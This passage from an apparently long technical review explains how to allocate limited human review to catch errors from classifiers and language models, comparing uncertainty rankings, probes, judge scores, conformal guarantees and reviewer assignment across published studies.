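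Setting the costs is often the hardest part in practice. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* notes that the cost of a rejection is hard to define in some applications, which is the reason for fixing an error rate instead. Lonkar combines the approaches by minimising expected cost subject to a cap on reviews and upper limits on critical errors. If no cut-off satisfies every limit, the system isn't ready for automatic use. Lonkar adds that the operator must not relax the cut-off after seeing the test errors.

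### Guaranteeing an error rate

An organization that fixes its tolerated error needs some correct labels, because it can't verify an error rate from scores alone. Candès and colleagues turn a random sample of expert labels into a guarantee, which they call probably approximately correct labelling. The operator chooses a tolerated error ε and a failure probability α, both often 5%, and then follows four steps:

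1. Draw outputs at random from the batch and have experts label them.
2. For each possible uncertainty cut-off, use the sample to calculate an upper confidence bound on the share of all outputs that would be both wrong and unreviewed.
3. Starting with the most certain outputs, raise the cut-off until the bound exceeds ε.
4. Have experts label every output at or above that cut-off.

With a probability of at least 1 − α, no more than a share ε of the finished labels are wrong. Raising the cut-off leaves more outputs unreviewed, so the true error cannot fall, and there is a first cut-off at which it exceeds ε. The procedure fails only if it goes past that point, which requires the confidence bound at that one cut-off to be too low. This happens with a probability of at most α, so trying thousands of cut-offs doesn't weaken the guarantee.

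The sample has to come from the batch itself, and the experts' labels count as the truth. The guarantee covers only that batch, not next month's cases. It holds even with a poor uncertainty score, but experts then have to label more cases.

In the tests, with ε and α both at 5%, experts had to label 86% of the articles on political bias, 82% of the misinformation texts and 72% of the headlines. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they had to label about 40%. Sending each news article to whichever of two language models seemed more reliable, while also learning new uncertainty scores, gave better predictions and scores, which cut the experts' share for political bias from 86% to 58% with the same target.

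The limit ε applies to all outputs, including the ones that experts labelled, so it can allow a high error rate among the unreviewed ones. In the earlier table, wrong labels made up 3% of all the political-bias articles, well within a 5% limit, but about one in six of the articles left to the model. Someone who relies on a single unreviewed label needs a limit on the residual error rate instead.

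### When a guarantee accepts nothing

Conformal methods make a similar decision case by case. They compare an output's confidence with that of labelled outputs the machine got wrong, and accept the output only if few of the wrong ones had confidence as high. This works if the new and labelled outputs are in effect drawn from the same pool, or if known weights correct for the difference.

*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) tests a weighted conformal rule on 121,070 short descriptions of grants to American colleges and universities, to decide which ones named research as their purpose. Three people had read a sample of 651 descriptions. The paper also tests Learn-then-Test, which allows a cut-off only if the labelled sample gives strong enough evidence that the error is below the target. With a target of at most 5% of dollars mislabelled, Learn-then-Test accepted machine labels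 covering 80% of the dollars outside the sample.

When the target was a number of texts instead of a dollar amount, the same methods accepted nothing. The sample favoured descriptions attached to large sums, so it held little information about the many attached to small sums. Anyone planning such a guarantee should therefore decide what to count before drawing the sample.

Even the dollar version has no proven guarantee in practice, because the Learn-then-Test calculation relies on a bound for equally weighted draws and these draws had unequal weights. No accepted set exceeded the target in 200 simulated repeats of the sampling under four invented sets of correct answers, but Koomullil describes this as a check on one design.

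### A target for rare events

Error-rate targets can be useless when the thing being detected is rare. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, studied a model that reads police reports of Texas road crashes and gives the probability that each report mentions a factor such as alcohol or phone use. Nearly all the factors are so rare that a system flagging nothing would be wrong less than 5% of the time. Under a 5% error target, none of the nine factors they could compare with official records needed human review.

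Rafe and Das set a target for precision instead. They asked what share of the flagged records people would have to read so that at least 90% of the remaining flags, accepted unread, would be correct. The answer was 0.8%, pooled over 16 factors and measured against 2,416 human judgments. They chose each cut-off on half of the reports and tested it on the other half, where the accepted flags had a precision of 90.6%. The lower confidence bound was 84.4%, so the data don't establish that the system met its target.

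The pooled figure also averages over large differences between factors. Six of the 16 factors needed no review, while people would have had to read 72% of the flags for wrong-way driving and 64% of those for unbelted occupants. An agency would have to plan staffing for each factor separately.

The source of the labels mattered even more. When Rafe and Das used the coded boxes on the police form as the reference, eight of the nine comparable factors required people to read essentially every flag. For alcohol, the share of flags people had to read rose from 5% to 100%. Officers often describe a factor in the report without ticking its box, so a correct flag can count as a false alarm. The model's probabilities also come in steps of 0.01, and 63% of the alcohol flags shared a single value. Accepting those flags lowered precision to 84% when measured against the coded boxes, and no cut-off could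 accept only some of them.

A precision target applies only to the reports a model flags. The flags for vehicle defects needed no review because 96% of them were right, but the model found only 54% of the reports that mentioned a defect, and reviewing more flags would not have found the rest.

### Ranking by what a review can repair

So far the outputs most likely to be wrong have come first in the queue, which is best if every caught error is worth the same. Park and colleagues instead rank answers by multiplying the risk of being wrong by how repairable and how serious the error seems, then dividing by the cost of the review. The priced rule gives a similar order if e, L and c can differ between outputs. Reviewing an error that the reviewer can't fix adds cost without making the error any less likely to remain.

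In their benchmark, this order caught about as many wrong answers as ranking by risk alone, but more than twice as many repairable ones. In a separate comparison with a fixed risk score and a 20% budget, adding repairability lowered the share of wrong answers left after repairs from 76.7% to 60.0%, the lowest possible with that budget. Adding seriousness as well raised the share to 66.7%, because some serious errors had no available repair.

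These gains depend on assumptions about which errors people can repair. The researchers treated wrong numbers as fully repairable but assigned a repairability of 0.09 to answers that overstated the scope of their evidence. In the results they report in detail, the review-value queue never reached any of these overstated answers. It also left more harm unreviewed than the risk queue when they weighted errors by seriousness. Review-value ranking still came out ahead in 84.3% of trials when the researchers randomly shifted the assumed values by up to 0.3. This shows some robustness, but no human reviewer took part, and the test doesn't replace measurements of real repairs.

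The benchmark also gives no credit for withholding a wrong answer that nobody can correct. Catching such an error is still useful for a chatbot that may decline to answer, so ranking by risk remains a sensible default there. Ranking by repairability is easier to justify where every question needs a correct answer.

### Reviewers, hours and queues

A budget stated as a share of outputs ignores differences in review length and between reviewers. Where reviews differ in length, Lonkar caps reviewer hours instead of the number of reviews. The queue should also be ordered by expected errors per minute of review, not just by the chance of error. Three outputs that each take 3 minutes and have a 15% chance of being wrong yield 0.45 expected errors in 9 minutes, while one output that takes 9 minutes and has a 30% chance yields 0.30.

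Reviewers also differ in their strengths. Researchers working on "learning to defer" try to send each case to whoever is most likely to get it right, whether the classifier or a particular person. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that if one expert is better than everyone else, this approach sends that expert every case, which no real team could do.

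Their system for reviewing fraud alerts has three parts. A classifier estimates the chance that an alert is fraud. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge the alert correctly, and it can learn this from past alerts even if only one analyst labelled each of them. An optimiser then assigns a whole batch of alerts at once to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's limit.

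Assigning the alerts in a batch together, rather than one at a time, can substantially increase the number of correct decisions. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of judging alert 1 correctly and a 90% chance on alert 2, while Ben's chances are 93% and 60%, and each has time for one alert. Giving alert 1 to Ana because she is better at it leaves alert 2 to Ben, for 1.55 expected correct decisions. Giving alert 1 to Ben and alert 2 to Ana raises that to 1.83.

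Alves and colleagues set each analyst's limit when the alerts arrive, so the system can adapt when someone is on leave. They also advise against training a classifier to specialise in the cases it will keep, because it would be weakest on the cases it had to take over if people were absent. Their method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% in tests with teams of nine analysts. They simulated the analysts because large public datasets with several people's decisions on the same cases are scarce, so the reduction with a real team could be quite different.

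If a fixed score cut-off sends 1,100 cases a day to a team that can check 1,000, the backlog grows by 100 a day, and after ten days a new case waits a full day for review. Delays also occur when the average workload is within capacity, because cases arrive unevenly. In a simple textbook model with one reviewer, random arrivals and random review times, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average length of a review, where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With reviews that average five minutes, the wait is 20 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 95 minutes at 95%. A team that must act quickly, for instance before a fraudulent payment clears, therefore needs a review budget somewhat below its full capacity.

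## Tests on labelled data with a simulated perfect reviewer

Much of the evidence on review budgets comes from tests that simulate the review, with no human reviewer. Researchers run the detector on a dataset with a reference label for every case, rank the outputs by review score, and count every error in the top share b as corrected. Because they know where all the errors are, they can calculate capture, yield and the residual error rate at any budget.

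These tests assume a perfect reviewer, who corrects every error sent to review. One set of labels is then enough to compare any number of rankings, but the ranking that does best in the test may not do best with real reviewers, who miss some errors. Suppose ranking A sends 300 errors to reviewers and ranking B sends 250. If reviewers find 80% of the errors in either queue, they correct 240 under A and 200 under B, so A is still better. But if A's errors are harder to spot, and reviewers find 70% of them and 90% of B's, they correct 210 under A and 225 under B, so B is better.

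A test with a simulated perfect reviewer can show which ranking puts more errors in front of people, but not how many of those errors they would correct, or which ranking would lead to more corrections if one queue is harder to review. The simulated reviewer's decisions match every reference label, including any that are wrong.

### Ranking comments by uncertainty or by toxicity

Kivlichan and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on comment moderation in 2021. They trained classifiers based on BERT, a language model far smaller than those behind today's chatbots, on Wikipedia discussion-page comments, 9.6% of which were toxic. They then tested the classifiers on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 English-language news sites, 2.5% of which were toxic. The news-site test is closer to real use, because a moderation system usually has to handle topics and slang missing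 from its training data.

The researchers compared five ways of estimating uncertainty, such as averaging the predictions of ten separately trained models. For each, they simulated eight review budgets, from 0.1% to 20% of comments, ranking the comments once by uncertainty and once by toxicity.

A perfect review raises accuracy by b × Y(b), so we can work out how much review would match the gain from a better detector. On the Wikipedia comments, a training method that gives more weight to difficult examples raised the basic model's accuracy from 92.3% to 94.8%. Reviewing 10% of the basic model's decisions would need a yield of about 25% to match that gain. Kivlichan and colleagues found that the better training and a 10% review raised accuracy by about the same amount.

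Accuracy was a poor guide on the news comments, because the basic model classified 96.3% of them correctly, while a system that left every comment up would have classified 97.5% correctly. The researchers therefore relied mainly on the combined system's AUROC for telling toxic comments from harmless ones. On the Wikipedia comments, switching from the toxicity ranking to the uncertainty ranking improved AUROC more than any change of model did, at every budget they tried. The improvement was only about 0.01, far smaller than the improvement in yield.

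On the news comments, the toxicity ranking overtook the uncertainty ranking in yield at a budget of about 2%. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that this is likely because the detector made more false alarms than misses. An invented example shows how that could produce the crossover. Suppose a detector removes 200 of 10,000 comments, 120 of them wrongly, and misses 80 toxic ones. The first 50 comments in the toxicity queue are those with the highest scores, and most were removed correctly, so reviewers find few errors. By the 200th review they have read every removed comment and caught all 120 false alarms, which is 60% of all errors. Under the uncertainty ranking, some of those 200 reviews go to comments just below the cut-off, where errors may be less common.

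When toxic comments are rarer, the detector raises fewer alarms, so a smaller budget is enough to review them all. This fits the researchers' observation that the crossover came earlier on the news comments than on the Wikipedia ones. The yields of models trained with extra weight on difficult examples showed no crossover.

The exact crossover on the Wikipedia comments is unclear. In the plot captions, it falls at a budget of 2% for yield, 10% for combined accuracy and 15% for capture. These budgets should be the same for any one model, because all three measures depend on the number of errors found. The captions may refer to different models, so none of these numbers is a sound basis for a staffing rule.

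The perfect-reviewer assumption may also favour the uncertainty ranking. Kivlichan and colleagues note that some uncertainty arises because people interpret a comment or the labelling instructions differently. Comments with scores near 0.5, which this ranking puts first in the queue, are likely to include many such cases, so a real moderator could disagree with the reference label on them. They left tests with real moderators to future work.

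### A probe against the model's own judgment

Gulati and Wunder applied the same design to answers from three open language models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models solved problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set. Gulati and Wunder then gave each model its own solution to classify as correct or incorrect.

Gulati and Wunder took two review scores from this second step. One is the probability of "yes", here called the judge score, and the other is a score that a probe computes from the model's activations. To build the probe, they looked for the attention heads, small components of the model, whose activations best separated right from wrong answers in the training data. They fed the activations of the best 32 heads into a small neural network and used the same settings in all six tests.

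With a 5% review budget, the probe caught more errors than the judge score in every test. The ceilings and yields below follow from the published error rates and capture figures.

| Model and test set | Error rate | Capture ceiling | Capture, probe | Capture, judge score | Yield, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 6.1% | 82.4% | 48.7% | 26.3% | 59% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 8.1% | 61.7% | 40.2% | 30.8% | 65% |
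| Llama, GSM8K | 17.8% | 28.0% | 22.7% | 12.0% | 81% |
| Gemma, MATH | 18.4% | 27.2% | 25.4% | 20.0% | 93% |
| Qwen, MATH | 27.0% | 18.6% | 17.0% | 15.7% | 92% |
| Llama, MATH | 49.4% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 8.0% | nearly 100% |

Random review would capture 5% of the errors in every row. In all six tests the error rate is higher than the budget, so capture divided by the ceiling equals the yield. The probe comes close to the ceiling in all three MATH tests, but a better ranking could catch considerably more of the errors in Gemma's school-level answers.

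The probe's advantage over the judge score ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points of capture. None of the six 95% intervals for the difference included zero, though the researchers did not adjust them for multiple comparisons. The smallest advantage, for Qwen on MATH, lowered the residual error rate by only 0.38 points. An organization might reasonably decide that this doesn't justify building a probe.

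The probe's advantage was less clear at larger budgets. At 10%, it was still ahead in all six tests, but two of the intervals included zero. At 20%, it remained ahead on MATH and for Llama on GSM8K, but its advantage for Gemma and Qwen on GSM8K had almost disappeared. This is easy to explain for Gemma, which made only 80 errors in 1,319 answers. A 20% budget allows 264 reviews, so even a mediocre ranking can reach most of the errors. For Gemma and Qwen on GSM8K, the probe is mainly useful to an organization with very few reviewers.

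Gulati and Wunder left out 534 of Llama's 5,000 MATH answers because Llama failed to finish them within the length limit. Counting them as errors would raise the error rate from 49.4% to 54.8% and lower the ceiling from 10.1% to 9.1%. It might also make the queue look better, since an answer that stops halfway is easy to spot. The automatic marking for MATH also treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, so some of the "errors" may be correct answers in another form, which a real reviewer would leave alone.

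#### Moving the probe to another dataset

These results all come from probes trained on thousands of correctly labelled answers by the same model to the same kind of problem, whereas the judge score needs no labels. Gulati and Wunder therefore also trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other.

The probe's AUROC fell in all six cases, by between 0.040 and 0.270, and in five of them it was then lower than the judge score's. The worst result was for Llama, where a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.595 on MATH, compared with 0.865 for one trained on MATH and 0.696 for the judge score. The exception was the Llama probe trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K, which had an AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.697 for the judge score.

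The researchers report AUROC for these transfers but not capture at 5%, so the loss for a small review team could be larger or smaller than the AUROC figures suggest. The identity between AUROC and average capture implies that, averaged over all budgets, the GSM8K-trained probe would catch about 55% of Llama's MATH errors, compared with 68% for the MATH-trained probe and 50% for random review.

The change of problems may not have caused the decline, because the two sets of answers also differed in the models' numerical precision and in the maximum answer length. But an organization that updates its software may also change several such things at once. Gulati and Wunder recommend retesting the probe on labelled answers after any change, and using the judge score when no labels are available.

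A detector using seven simple text features, including answer length and digit count, transferred better. Its AUROC never fell by more than 0.030 when it was moved to the other dataset. When trained on GSM8K and tested on Llama's MATH answers, it scored 0.771, better than both the transferred probe and the judge. But it scored below the judge in four of the other five cases, so it isn't a safe replacement either.

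#### Replacing the perfect reviewer with a real correction

Gulati and Wunder also ran an experiment in which the correction could fail. They had the model solve each selected problem five more times and took its most common answer, instead of assuming that a person fixed the original. When Llama did this for every GSM8K problem, it corrected 120 of about 229 wrong answers and made 28 right answers wrong.

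With 10% of the problems selected, choosing them by the probe raised Llama's accuracy by 2.2 points more than choosing at random and 1.2 points more than using the judge score. For Gemma, the probe and the judge score led to the same accuracy, although the probe caught nearly twice as many errors as the judge score in the simulated review of Gemma's answers at 5%. The two experiments used different budgets and separately generated answers, and retrying a problem is quite different from asking a person to check it, so the results are not directly comparable. They still show that a better ranking of errors need not lead to more corrections when some errors are beyond the corrector's ability.

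### Translations ranked by a stronger model

Researchers have to produce the reference labels themselves when no answer key exists. Metzger (*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, 2026) studied translations from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Three language models each translated 15,493 passages into English, producing 46,479 translations. Few people can check these, so Metzger asked which translations they should read first.

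Metzger sampled 3,000 translations and had three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, label each as valid or as containing a minor or major error. A major error changes the meaning, for instance by reversing a negation or omitting essential content. The models were given an existing human translation for reference, and each translation received the majority label.

The best review score came from the same three models. This time they were given only the Pali and the new translation, not the human version, and rated the translation from 0 to 100. The 10% of the sample with the lowest average ratings contained 81.6% of the major errors.

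A ranking that needed fewer resources gave equal weight to three measures: how unusual the Pali passage was, the translation's numerical distance from the source text, and how far it was from the other two models' versions. Passages with rare words and few stock phrases counted as unusual, because they tend to be harder to translate. The top 20% of all translations by this initial score contained an estimated 40.0% of the major errors.

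The stronger judge's 81.6% capture rate, at half the budget, can't be compared directly with the weaker judge's 40.0%, because the two percentages describe different populations. Metzger weighted the 40.0% to represent the whole corpus. The 81.6% is an unweighted figure for the sample, which deliberately included a large number of risky translations.

The sample contained all 500 translations with the highest initial risk scores, plus 500 from each of five lower-risk groups. Of the 207 major errors in the sample, 140 were in the highest-risk group. In the full corpus, that group accounts for only about 140 of an estimated 1,363 major errors. Each translation sampled from the lowest-risk group represents almost 19 others in that group. The share of translations with a major error was 6.9% in the sample but an estimated 2.9% in the corpus.

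Metzger later improved the cheaper score by giving most weight to the rarity of the passage and dropping the comparison with the source text. This version has figures for both populations, so it shows how much the sampling matters:

| Ranking and set | Source of labels | Share with a major error | Budget | Capture | Capture ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge, sample | Three models | 6.9% | 10% | 81.6% | 100% |
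| Stronger judge, sample | Three models | 6.9% | 20% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Improved cheaper score, sample | Three models | 6.9% | 10% | 47.3% | 100% |
| Improved cheaper score, sample | Three models | 6.9% | 20% | 71.0% | 100% |
| Improved cheaper score, weighted to corpus | Three models | 2.9% | 20% | 60.6% | 100% |
| Initial cheaper score, weighted to corpus | Three models | 2.9% | 20% | 40.0% | 100% |
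| Stronger judge, human-checked set | The author | 18.2% | 10% | 47.3% | 54.9% |

At 20%, the improved score captures 71.0% of the major errors in the sample but 60.6% in the corpus. Even the 60.6% may be slightly too high, because Metzger chose the weights using the same labels. When he chose them on some passages and tested them on others, the score captured an average of 54.9%.

In a fair comparison, using the same 3,000 translations and the same budget, the stronger judge caught 81.6% of the major errors and the improved cheaper score caught 47.3%. The judge is clearly better, though the gap is smaller than in the headline figures. Its capture rate in the full corpus is unknown. The rate could be lower, because any error the judge missed in the low-risk groups would represent many others, or higher, because major errors are rarer in the corpus and a 10% budget would allow more reviews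 for each one.

#### How far the labels can be trusted

The same three models labelled the errors and produced the winning score, so some of the score's success could come from testing it against those models' own labels. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, checked this by labelling 500 of the translations himself.

The author and the panel of models gave the same label to 72.4% of the translations they both labelled. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.559. The panel caught 93.4% of the translations he labelled as major errors, but it was too strict. Of the 117 translations it labelled as major errors, he considered 26 to have only minor errors and six to be valid. It also found fault with about a third of the translations he considered valid.

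The top 10% of the stronger judge's ranking held 47.3% of the major errors according to Metzger's own labels, down from 81.6% with machine labels. The human-checked set deliberately included many difficult cases, and 91 of its 500 translations had major errors, so 50 reviews could catch at most 54.9% of them. The ranking caught 43, a yield of 86%. The low capture ceiling may explain the drop, which Metzger attributes to the change from machine labels to human ones.

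Some of the decline is real, since the judge's AUROC for major errors fell from 0.970 with the panel's labels to 0.924 with the author's. This may be partly because he chose so many borderline cases for the second set. The human check therefore supports the ranking somewhat better than the fall in capture implies, but it is still the opinion of one person, who also designed the study.

The ranking's success depended on scoring the translations with better models than the ones that produced them. Metzger repeated the scoring with a panel of models closer in ability to the translators, none of which scored its own translations. At a 10% review budget, the share of errors caught fell from 81.6% to 61.4% with the panel's labels, and from 47.3% to 36.3% with his own. An organization that already translates with the best available model should probably expect results closer to the lower figures.

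### Errors made by a simple scoring rule

Language models increasingly grade other models' answers, and people can check only some of the verdicts. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* includes a review-budget test for this kind of grading, but its detector is a fixed scoring rule applied to human scores, not a language model. People compared pairs of AI responses on four criteria and then chose an overall winner. The rule picked the response that won on more criteria, and its verdict counted as a directional error if the person had preferred the other response overall.

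The review queue consisted of the verdicts where two criteria favoured the winner, one favoured the loser and the fourth was tied. These made up 2,222 of the 26,710 verdicts (8.3%) and contained 263 of the 487 directional errors, for a capture of 54.0% and a yield of about 12%. Random review of the same number of verdicts would have captured about 8%. The ceiling was 100%, because only 1.8% of verdicts were errors and the queue was large enough to hold them all.

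This queue needed no training data, but at that budget it was no better than a statistical model trained on earlier comparisons to predict errors. It was weaker at smaller budgets because the rule gives all 2,222 verdicts the same priority. A team that could check only 1% of the verdicts would have to pick from those 2,222 at random and would catch about 6.5% of the errors, compared with 13.1% for the trained model.

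The paper's stricter count, which treats a verdict as wrong if the person called the comparison a tie, raises the number of errors to 2,035. The published totals imply that the same queue contains 483 of them. Capture falls from 54% to about 24%, while yield rises from 12% to 22%. On this count, the trained model was better at every budget tested, and at a 20% budget it captured 61.3% of the errors, compared with 33.5% for the simple queue. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether naming a winner in a tied comparison is a mistake worth catching.

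### What a comparable report has to state

Capture figures from different tests can be compared only if each report gives the budget, the error rate, the rule for counting errors and the source of the labels. If the test set is a deliberately chosen sample, the report should also state whether the result is weighted to reflect the cases the detector will handle in use.

The capture ceiling can be calculated from the budget and error rate, but authors should print it beside the result because readers rarely work it out. The random baseline is equally easy to overlook. The improved cheaper score for Pali captured 60.6% of major errors in the corpus, where random review would have caught 20%. The simple queue for scoring errors captured 54.0%, which is lower but more impressive because random review would have caught only 8.3%.

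Every capture figure also needs an uncertainty interval based on the number of errors, not the size of the test set. Metzger gives none for the 81.6%, which represents 169 of 207 errors. If those errors are treated as independent, the 95% interval is roughly 76% to 86%, without allowing for labelling mistakes.

When two rankings use the same outputs, the report should give an interval for the difference between their captures. Gulati and Wunder do this by repeatedly resampling the test answers and recalculating both captures. For Qwen on GSM8K, the probe caught 43 of 107 errors and the judge score caught 33. The interval for the difference takes account of the errors that both rankings caught, and it excludes zero even though the separate intervals overlap (about 31% to 50% for the probe and 23% to 40% for the judge score).

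**Tie handling** matters most when a score has few possible values. If Gulati and Wunder had used the judge's yes-or-no verdict instead of its probability, Qwen's AUROC on GSM8K would have dropped from 0.873 to 0.582, because nearly all the ranking information would have been lost. Even with probabilities, up to 56 answers tied at one of the cut-offs they tested, so researchers should report how they chose which tied answers to review.

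## Confident errors and unfamiliar data

If reviewers check the detector's least certain predictions first, its confident errors come last in the queue, such as a toxic comment that it gave only a 0.02 probability of being toxic.

Suppose 150 of the 500 errors in the running example are among the 2,000 outputs the detector is surest of. Moderators working down the queue reach those outputs only after 8,000 reviews, so any budget up to 80% can capture at most the other 350 errors, or 70%. The capture ceiling doesn't reflect this limit, because it assumes a perfect ranking.

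More reviewers don't help much either. If the moderators have found all 350 reachable errors by a budget of 20%, 150 errors remain among the 8,000 unreviewed outputs, a residual error rate of 1.9%. A budget of 50% catches no more errors, and the residual error rate rises to 3% because the extra reviews only remove correct outputs from the unreviewed pile.

An operator could learn from labelled examples that 7.5% of the detector's most confident outputs are wrong, and then move all the outputs in that group up the review queue. But moderators would have to read about 13 of them to find each error. To find the errors with less reading, they would need information that the detector's confidence doesn't contain.

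### Errors that a model repeats

One common way to measure a language model's uncertainty is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers differ. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors this method misses. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further attempts all gave the same wrong answer. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Better models may therefore make fewer errors in total, but a larger share that can't be found by repeating the question.

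Semantic entropy, a measure of how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This gap follows almost by definition, since an answer that never varies has the lowest possible entropy and can at best tie with a correct one. The AUROC of the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true also fell by 0.09 to 0.15 on self-consistent errors, which is more informative because that estimate doesn't depend on resampling.

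Asking a model how confident it is can be even less useful. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits an Apple language model that runs on the user's device. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%, with an AUROC of 0.53 on trivia questions and 0.52 on school-level mathematics. Using those confidence scores to choose which answers to review would be little better than choosing at random.

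### Confident errors in financial answers

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) measured how many confident errors a review budget catches. Three open language models answered questions from FinQA, a set of about 6,100 usable calculation questions on company filings. Wang counted an answer as confident if eight resampled answers all matched it. Between 15% and 23% of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

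For Qwen3-8B, the resamples agreed on about 62% of all errors, so reviewing every answer on which they disagreed would use a budget of about 18% and catch only 38% of the errors.

Wang compared three review scores that need less computation. The first was the model's self-assessment, much like the judge score in Gulati and Wunder's tests. The second used a classifier, trained on labelled answers, to combine this self-assessment with the probabilities of the answer's words. The third was a probe trained on the same labels. The table gives the results at a 20% budget, where random review would catch 20% of either kind of error. The error rates, ceilings and shares of confident errors were calculated from Wang's published counts.

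| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 40% | 32% |
| Confident errors, as a share of all errors | 62% | 13% | 44% |
| Capture ceiling | 66% | 50% | 63% |
| Capture, self-assessment | 37% | 36% | 32% |
| Capture, combined output signals | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Capture, probe | 45% | 38% | 44% |
| Confident errors caught, self-assessment | 23% | 7% | 22% |
| Confident errors caught, combined output signals | 25% | 11% | 22% |
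| Confident errors caught, probe | 40% | 26% | 33% |

When Llama's self-assessment was used to choose items for review, reviewers caught 7% of its confident errors, about a third of what random review would catch. Ordering the queue by doubt can be worse than chance for these errors because the review budget goes to items the model is less sure of.

For Qwen, the probe's whole advantage over self-assessment came from catching more confident errors. The figures imply that it caught about 53% of the doubtful ones, compared with about 60% for self-assessment. Llama made few confident errors, so catching more of them barely changed its total. An organization should therefore find out how many of its detector's errors are confident before paying for a probe. Even with the probe, 60% of Qwen's confident errors went unreviewed.

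Wang also tried splitting the budget, with the first part going to visibly uncertain answers and the rest to those the probe ranked as most suspect. This didn't reliably beat using the probe alone. For Llama, it reduced the share of confident errors caught from 26% to 16%, because the tuning had given 80% of the budget to the uncertain answers.

The AUROC figures should be compared with a baseline above the usual 0.5, because in a pilot, a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights scored 0.625 by picking up surface features of the text. Among confident answers on FinQA, the real probes scored between 0.70 and 0.77, and the best single output signals scored between 0.55 and 0.62.

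When Wang trained the probe on FinQA and tested it on TAT-QA, another set of questions about financial reports, or vice versa, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually leaving it worse than the signals that needed no training. Gulati and Wunder found much the same when they moved their probes between sets of mathematics problems. On TAT-QA itself, there were too few errors to establish an advantage for the probe at a 20% budget. Wang tested only numerical answers from models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, with Qwen's reasoning mode turned off, so results could differ for larger models and free-text answers.

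### Attacks the detector has never seen

Confident errors also appear when the incoming data change. A network-security classifier may label a new kind of attack as harmless with high confidence because it resembles normal traffic more than it resembles any attack in the training data. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) proposes using part of the review budget to check whether another queue would catch more of these errors.

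Their alternative queue compares the detector's prediction for a case with its predictions for connected cases, such as traffic that shares an address, and measures how unusual that combination is for the predicted class. A harmless server linked to many suspicious devices won't necessarily rank high if servers of that kind often have such connections. In the four main tests, the queue also prioritised cases the detector had classified as harmless.

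With 1,000 reviews available, the method works as follows:

1. Take the 1,000 cases the detector is least sure of. This is the original queue.
2. Choose the 333 highest-ranked cases in the alternative queue that are outside the original one. Pair them with the 333 cases in the original queue that the alternative ranks lowest.
3. Draw 25 pairs at random and review both cases in each. A pair counts for the alternative if only its case was an error, and for the original if only the original's case was.
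4. Estimate the probability that swapping the remaining pairs would catch more errors. Make the swap if it is at least 95% and at least three pairs have favoured one side. Drop the idea if it is below 5%, and otherwise review more pairs.

If the method stops after 25 pairs, it has used 50 reviews. The other 950 go to the 308 remaining cases on the winning side and the 642 most doubtful of the cases that were never up for exchange. Even then, reviewing both cases in each pair leaves 25 cases at the end of the queue unreviewed.

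Tao and Jiang left one type of attack out of each detector's training data, then included it in the cases the detector had to classify. The review budget was 10% of cases, and every review revealed the correct label. The table shows the average number of errors corrected. Trust Score, an existing method, compares a case's distance from training examples of the predicted class with its distance from other classes.

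| Dataset and unseen attack | Reviews | Least certain first | PairAudit | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, Fuzzers | 2,531 | 225 | 328 | 201 |
| CICIDS2017, DoS Hulk | 2,712 | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 |
| X-IIoTID, RDOS | 1,419 | 440 | 781 | 399 |
| TON-IoT, XSS | 1,141 | 383 | 463 | 550 |

PairAudit corrected between 21% and 77% more errors than the uncertainty queue for the same number of reviews. Trust Score did better than PairAudit on two tasks but worse than the uncertainty queue on the other two. Some of PairAudit's gain could have come from putting supposedly harmless cases first. Tao and Jiang checked this on two tasks by applying the same priority to the uncertainty queue, and PairAudit still corrected more errors.

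PairAudit's gains came from unseen attacks, and it sometimes corrected fewer errors on familiar cases. On X-IIoTID, it corrected 461 more errors on the unseen attack and about 121 fewer on everything else.

Testing the alternative took 5% to 7% of the budget in these four tasks, and all 21,600 runs then adopted it. These tasks therefore show that the alternative queue was good, but not that the test was needed. The evidence for the test comes mainly from a control task, in which the classifier assigned physics researchers to fields and one field was missing from its training data. The uncertainty queue corrected 1,120 errors there, and swapping without a test would have reduced that to 863. PairAudit rejected the swap after 66 reviews and corrected 1,097 errors, 23 fewer than the uncertainty queue alone but 234 more than swapping without a test.

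A new attack can also produce far more errors than people can review. In one of the additional tests, two-thirds of the 7,482 cases belonged to an unseen subtype, and the detector misclassified nearly all of those. It made at least 4,870 errors, but the budget covered only 749 reviews, so no queue could have caught more than about 15% of them. PairAudit corrected 445 errors, compared with 407 for the uncertainty queue. In such a case, retraining the detector would probably help more than improving the queue.

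Tao and Jiang chose the tasks retrospectively and did not model reviewer mistakes. The repeated runs mostly vary the order of the pairs, so they give little evidence of how the method would perform against other attacks.

### Two records of the same case

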